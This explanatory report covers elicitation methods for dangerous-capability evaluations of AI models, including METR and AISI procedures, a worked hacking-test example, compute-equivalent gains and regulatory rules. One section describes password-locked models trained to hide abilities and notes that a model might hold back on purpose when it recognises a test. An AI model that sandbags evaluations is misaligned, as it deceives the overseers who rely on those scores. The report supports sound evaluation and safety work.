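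The best way to tell whether a harness gives general help or contains built-in solutions is to try it on tasks its builders haven't seen. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then ran the harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these, while in another game it scored 0% both ways. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with. The foundation concludes that specially built harnesses don't carry over to new games, but the first result suggests that this harness did carry over to at least one. The model evidently could win that game, but the official prompt hadn't brought out that ability.

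Wang and colleagues found that rewriting the harness for each task improved results on ARC-AGI-3 by 80% over repeated attempts with a fixed harness. The model did the rewriting itself, using what it had learned from playing, so the gain is closer to elicitation than to outside help, even though the finished harness might be useless for any other game.

The foundation leaves harnesses out of its official scores because it wants to measure how models handle problems that nobody has prepared them for. An evaluator assessing misuse needs the ceiling score, which should cover any harness that attackers could build or download, regardless of who supplied the ideas. The foundation also expects the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. A large gain from a general harness may therefore show what the next model will do without one.

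## Elicitation before a capability evaluation: procedures, tests and rules

No evaluator can try every prompt and harness that an attacker might build, so anyone measuring a ceiling score needs rules for what to try and when to stop. In 2024, METR published guidelines for this as part of its resources for testing whether models can do dangerous work by themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

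### METR's guidelines and AISI's protocol

METR wrote its guidelines for a team with one model, a fixed set of tasks and a decision to make about risk. The score should reflect what people could get from the model with a plausible amount of further work, but the team only has to do a moderate amount of that work, then read the runs that still fail and correct the ones with an easy fix. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can finish within a month.

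AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers, who run elicitation experiments on hacking, autonomous AI and criminal misuse. It is meant to make their experiments reproducible and comparable. The researchers report the techniques that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones.

| | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A score for judging one model's risk | Experiments that other teams can repeat and compare |
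| Preparation | Basic training in using tools and following instructions, then work on practice tasks | A baseline, a chosen type of analysis and a pilot study |
| Failures | Sort them by how fixable they look, including those in the final test | Find and fix the egregious ones |
| At the end | An account of every failed run, and a declaration that the team knows of no easy way to do much better | Positive and negative results in a shared format |

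METR gives far more detail on handling failures, while AISI pays more attention to attackers, who differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. Neither procedure has much experimental support. METR labelled its resources version 0.1 and had not yet run a full evaluation with the guidelines when it wrote them. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of its checklist as norms that are still evolving.

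### A hacking test from baseline to decision

An invented example shows how the steps of both procedures fit together. A developer has 405 private hacking tasks and has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve half of them.

1. *Name the attacker.* The team assumes a small criminal group with competent programmers, three months and $20,000 to spend on using the model. It writes this down before testing, so that nobody can adjust the attacker to suit the result.
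2. *Divide the tasks.* The team sets aside 5 tasks for trying things out by hand, 300 for practice and 100 for the final test. Nobody looks at the last 100 yet.
3. *Set a baseline.* With a one-line instruction and a simple harness, the model solves 93 of the 300 practice tasks.
4. *Improve the prompts and tools.* Clearer instructions raise this to 108. A command line and a way to keep notes raise it to 141.
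5. *Read the failures and fix what looks fixable.* Many of the remaining failures are refusals, which a persistent attacker could probably get around. The team switches to a version of the model that the developer has trained not to refuse, and it solves 162.
6. *Run the final test once.* The model solves 49 of the 100 unseen tasks. In 8 of the 51 failed runs, the harness had cut off the end of the task description. The team repairs this and repeats those runs, and 5 succeed.
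7. *Add a safety margin.* The team expects outsiders to find another 10 points of improvement while the model is in use, so the developer will act at 40% instead of 50%.
8. *Report what the team tried*, including the changes that didn't help.

| Stage | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93 of 300 | 31% |
| Clearer instructions | 108 of 300 | 36% |
| Better tools added | 141 of 300 | 47% |
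| Version that doesn't refuse | 162 of 300 | 54% |
| Final test, first run | 49 of 100 | 49% |
| Final test, harness repaired | 54 of 100 | 54% |

The baseline has a standard error of √(0.31 × 0.69/300), or 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 36%. A team that stopped at the baseline could have announced with apparent confidence that the model was below the 50% threshold. But the interval reflects only the sampling error from the choice of tasks, not the effect of prompts and tools that nobody tried.

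The final 54% has a standard error of 5 points, so the model's true score with this set-up could be a little under 50%. That doesn't help the developer much, because the developer needs evidence that the model is not dangerous. With 100 tasks and a limit of 40%, the model would have to score about 30% or less for the whole 95% interval to fall below the limit.

The division of tasks follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes representing nine countries and the EU. The guide suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for practice and 20% to 30% for the final test. The network considers tuning and reporting on the same data to be among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guide mainly covers simpler automated tests than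 this one, but many of its practices also apply to agents.

These percentages don't suit every benchmark. A quarter of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond is only about 50, and a score of 60% on 50 questions has a standard error of 7 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of practice tasks matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark could tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

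### Which failures to fix

A low pass rate can have causes that no amount of extra capability would cure. AISI gives refusals and trouble with external tools as examples. METR's guidelines divide failures into three groups:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or an agent that hands in its work unchecked with most of its budget unspent.
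- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical concept or lose track of something it read earlier.
- *Trade-offs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on long tasks, but an agent told to hurry will make more mistakes.

The evaluator corrects every spurious failure, even in the final test. The evaluator also makes a good-faith effort to fix real failures on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count against the model. Trade-offs can be treated as either spurious or real failures, as long as the evaluator decides which beforehand.

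A useful test for a missing fact is whether the evaluator could put it in every prompt. Today's date or an explanation of the tools passes this test, but a hint about one task doesn't, because it supplies part of the solution. Simple formatting mistakes also count as spurious failures, so the GSM8K reply that correctly found 91 trees but ended with "after 10 years" would be re-marked as correct.

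Correcting failures at the end of a test can also inflate the score. Suppose ten runs failed by chance on tasks that the model solves half the time. If the evaluator blames a harmless quirk of the harness, changes it and repeats the runs, about five will succeed even though the change did nothing. METR accepts that evaluators may overestimate a model by treating real failures as spurious, and underestimate it by missing failures that were fixable. In the invented example, the team could guard against overestimating the model by checking that the missing text was necessary for all eight tasks.

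Evaluators also need to read successful runs, since a model may have copied a solution file left in the test environment. METR is stricter about discarding successes than about correcting failures, because a developer who wants a low score could make excuses to discard successes. It advises changing and repeating a task only if the task has a clear bug or a person finds it easier than intended.

All these runs have to be read, and METR calls its method labour-intensive. The network's guide suggests using language models to search the records for refusals and cheating, after checking a sample of the models' judgements against human judgements.

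### When to stop, and what to write down

Under METR's guidelines, a team can stop practising once it has fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure that remains. If new types keep appearing, it can stop after addressing the five most important. The guidelines require only that the team know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement, so someone who tried a hundred strategies might still find one that worked far better.

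This rule is practical, but it depends on what the team thinks to try. In the invented example, clearer instructions added 5 points, tools added 11 and removing refusals added 7. If the team had tried only new wordings, the score might have levelled off at 36%, and the team could have stopped before finding the largest improvement. An evaluator should therefore try different kinds of change before relying on a plateau. A better check, which METR also suggests, is to have a second team try to beat the score.

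*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's methods, points out that a pass rate alone does not show what another week of work would achieve. A report should therefore give the score after each change and the effort each change took. The network's guide recommends that evaluators record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also record the exact model version, the company running it, the prompt templates, the reasoning setting, the scoring rules and whether safeguards were on.

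Gringras and Salahshoor argue that without such a record, a statement about a model's capability applies only to one test configuration. They call the resulting shortfall in academic papers the publication elicitation gap. It depends on publication delays, access to models and reporting habits as well as on the tests.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A developer could therefore publish how much effort it put into elicitation, the types of method it used and the scores, and show the working prompts only to outside reviewers.

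### Models trained to hide an ability

Researchers usually can't tell whether elicitation has revealed a model's full ability, because they don't know what that ability is. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding a known ability. They trained open models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't.

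They then tried to recover the ability without the password through fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering MMLU questions. The results depended on what examples the researchers had:

- *Good examples.* For tasks with long written answers, one good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter contains so much less information than a worked solution.
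- *Examples from a weaker model.* With answers written by Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they had.
- *Only a way to mark answers.* The researchers also used reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability in writing code and explaining errors. It worked poorly in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak one, because it produced too few right answers to learn from.

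Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to unlock others. Fine-tuning on some kinds of mathematics problem restored performance on the rest, and this often worked even when each subject had its own password.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal but a little training can restore. They are much weaker evidence about how far a better prompt would help. The researchers did not set out to measure that, and Greenblatt and colleagues advise against using their models to judge prompting methods, because they did nothing to make the locks resistant to clever prompts.

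An ordinary weak prompt also differs from a missing password, because nobody has trained the model to do badly when it receives one. The prompt may ask for an answer without working, leave out a requirement or use a format that the scorer can't read. An evaluator can often fix these faults by rewriting the prompt, but couldn't guess a password that way. On MMLU, the locked models gave poor answers, as they had been trained to do, even when the prompt included a correctly answered example.

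Abilities that stay hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover than these were. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the models to be good at the task before locking them, so the hidden skill was probably unusually easy to recover. In a small test with models locked from the start of their training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. A model might also hold back deliberately when it recognises a test. The network's guide advises evaluators to report any sign of this in the model's writing, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

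If the evaluator has permission to fine-tune the model, fine-tuning is worth trying when prompts have failed. If a handful of good examples raises the score a lot, the model very likely had the ability already, since a few examples can't teach it a whole subject. If the score stays low even with good examples, the model is more likely to lack the ability. But good examples will be hard to get when the model outperforms the people or models supplying them. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

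Fine-tuning doesn't replace the other steps, because it can't show what a model would do with better tools. It may also go beyond what the assumed attacker could do. A criminal using a chatbot usually can't fine-tune the model behind it, but someone who has downloaded a model can.

### Five to twenty times the training compute

Improvements from different methods are hard to compare when each comes from a different benchmark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting them into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and a new prompt raises this to p\*. If a model without the prompt would need compute C′ to reach p\*, then:

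Compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

If each doubling of training compute added 4 points to a benchmark score, a prompt that added 10 points would raise the score as much as multiplying training compute by 2^(10/4), or about 5.7.

The researchers ran no experiments of their own. They looked through published results for cases where a smaller model with some improvement beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20. These are some of their other estimates:

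| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, and lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent that can learn from its mistakes | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

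Davidson and colleagues found that most elicitation methods improved capability as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The popular summary, which AISI repeats, gives the range as 5 to 20 times, but 20 is not an upper limit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Epoch AI's short summary of the paper under the same title, gives a typical range of 5 to 30. An outsider with only a chat window couldn't use some of these methods, such as training on cleaner data.

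A gain on one benchmark doesn't carry over to everything else. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would without helping it with history, while a larger training run tends to help with both. An evaluator also can't simply multiply the gains from several methods. Davidson and colleagues left open how much the methods would improve performance when combined, and they didn't have high confidence in any individual estimate.

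The estimates also come from models of 2023 and earlier, which didn't reason unless prompted to. When a step-by-step instruction adds nothing to a reasoning model's score, as in some of the Wharton tests, the instruction's compute-equivalent gain is 1. Using "5 to 20 times" as the safety margin for a 2026 model would therefore be a mistake. Better harnesses can still bring large gains on some tasks, but evaluators have to measure those gains on current models.

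The study's argument about access is less dated: far more people can improve a model's capabilities than could have trained it. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much, and a new prompt costs almost nothing to use.

### What governments and companies require

The most specific European rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires evaluations to be internally valid (sound for the conditions tested), externally valid (sound in real conditions) and reproducible by others. Signatories must also use up-to-date methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and match the elicitation that misusers could realistically achieve. The appendix does not specify how many hours,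 attempts or dollars this should take.

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI similarly tries to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get from a model. It uses the model's highest settings, the best available harnesses and a version that hardly ever refuses. These measures cover several steps of the procedure, but the quality of a particular evaluation still depends on how well OpenAI carries them out.

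Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe setting capability thresholds and matching each to a score on a set of tasks. A low enough score supports what they call an inability safety case, an argument that the model can't cause the harm and so needs no safeguards against it. Weak elicitation is especially serious here because it can lower the score on which the whole argument rests. They acknowledge that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company's testers. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. In a capability test, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse compensates in a similar way.

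Developers need to justify their choice of elicitation techniques as well as list them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' policies partly on whether they justified their elicitation as a match for likely attackers. One company got half marks because its policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but gave no evidence that these were sufficient and didn't relate them to what attackers could do. The policy covered the fourth step of the procedure above but omitted the first.

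Current US guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network based its July guide partly on this draft and added more advice on elicitation for outside evaluators. On 24 November, NIST released a second draft, on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, and asked for comments by 22 February. It announced this draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI apparently stands for superintelligence.

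The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing AI. The White House declined to give key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, the public can't tell whether the framework sets any standard for elicitation.

### METR's 2026 harness tests against its own guidelines

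METR's comparison of its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex is a recent outside evaluation that describes its elicitation unusually clearly. It includes several of the steps. METR had a baseline for each model, tried a larger token budget, read enough runs to see how they ended, and reported results that showed no benefit.

METR didn't correct GPT-5's tendency to end its Codex runs early, though. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, this would count as a spurious failure, because a general instruction could probably prevent it on almost any task. METR's finding that Codex did no better than a plain harness is therefore good evidence about the product as sold, but it doesn't establish the best score GPT-5 could reach in Codex.

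METR was checking whether its usual harnesses put models at a disadvantage, so it had no attacker to specify and no risk threshold to apply. Anyone using the same results for a safety decision would need another round of elicitation. They could write a sentence telling the agent that it is working alone and must finish the task, test that sentence on practice tasks, and then rerun the full set.

The biology study of novices departed further from the procedure by scoring standalone models' refusals as zeros. This is reasonable for estimating what an honest user would get, but an evaluator assessing misuse would have to repeat the test with versions of the models that don't refuse, or report that the scores reflect both the safeguards and the capability.

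### Realistic attackers and later improvements

The main objection to this work is that it can exaggerate the danger. A team of specialists with a month and a model that doesn't refuse requests may reach a score that hardly any criminal could. In the laboratory trial, novices with good models and four hours of training did not clearly do better than those with only the internet. If developers base their safeguards on the specialists' score, they may delay useful products and block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers.

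Naming the attacker at the start partly answers this objection. The network's guide likewise defines elicitation as bringing out a model's abilities at the level relevant to the question, which isn't always the highest possible.

But attackers' abilities can grow after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues argue for a safety buffer, in which safeguards begin at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous, because others will keep finding better prompts, tools and harnesses. The later ARC-AGI-3 results with custom harnesses suggest that Claude Opus 5 could do more than its official score showed, though those results came from easier games.

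How much weight this reply deserves depends on whether an improvement can be copied. A novice can download an expert's published prompt or harness in minutes, but not the expert's ability to notice a wrong answer or carry out a delicate procedure by hand. An evaluator could therefore assume expert quality for everything attackers can copy and realistic quality for everything they have to do themselves. In the hacking example, the team would use the best harness it could build but wouldn't let a professional hacker correct the model during a run.

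The margin should also depend on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can retest it every few months with the newest harnesses, and can add safeguards or withdraw it if the score rises, so its margin only has to cover improvements found before the next test. A company that lets people download a model can't take it back, so its margin has to allow for every improvement people might find for as long as anyone has a copy. Its tests before release should also include fine-tuning.
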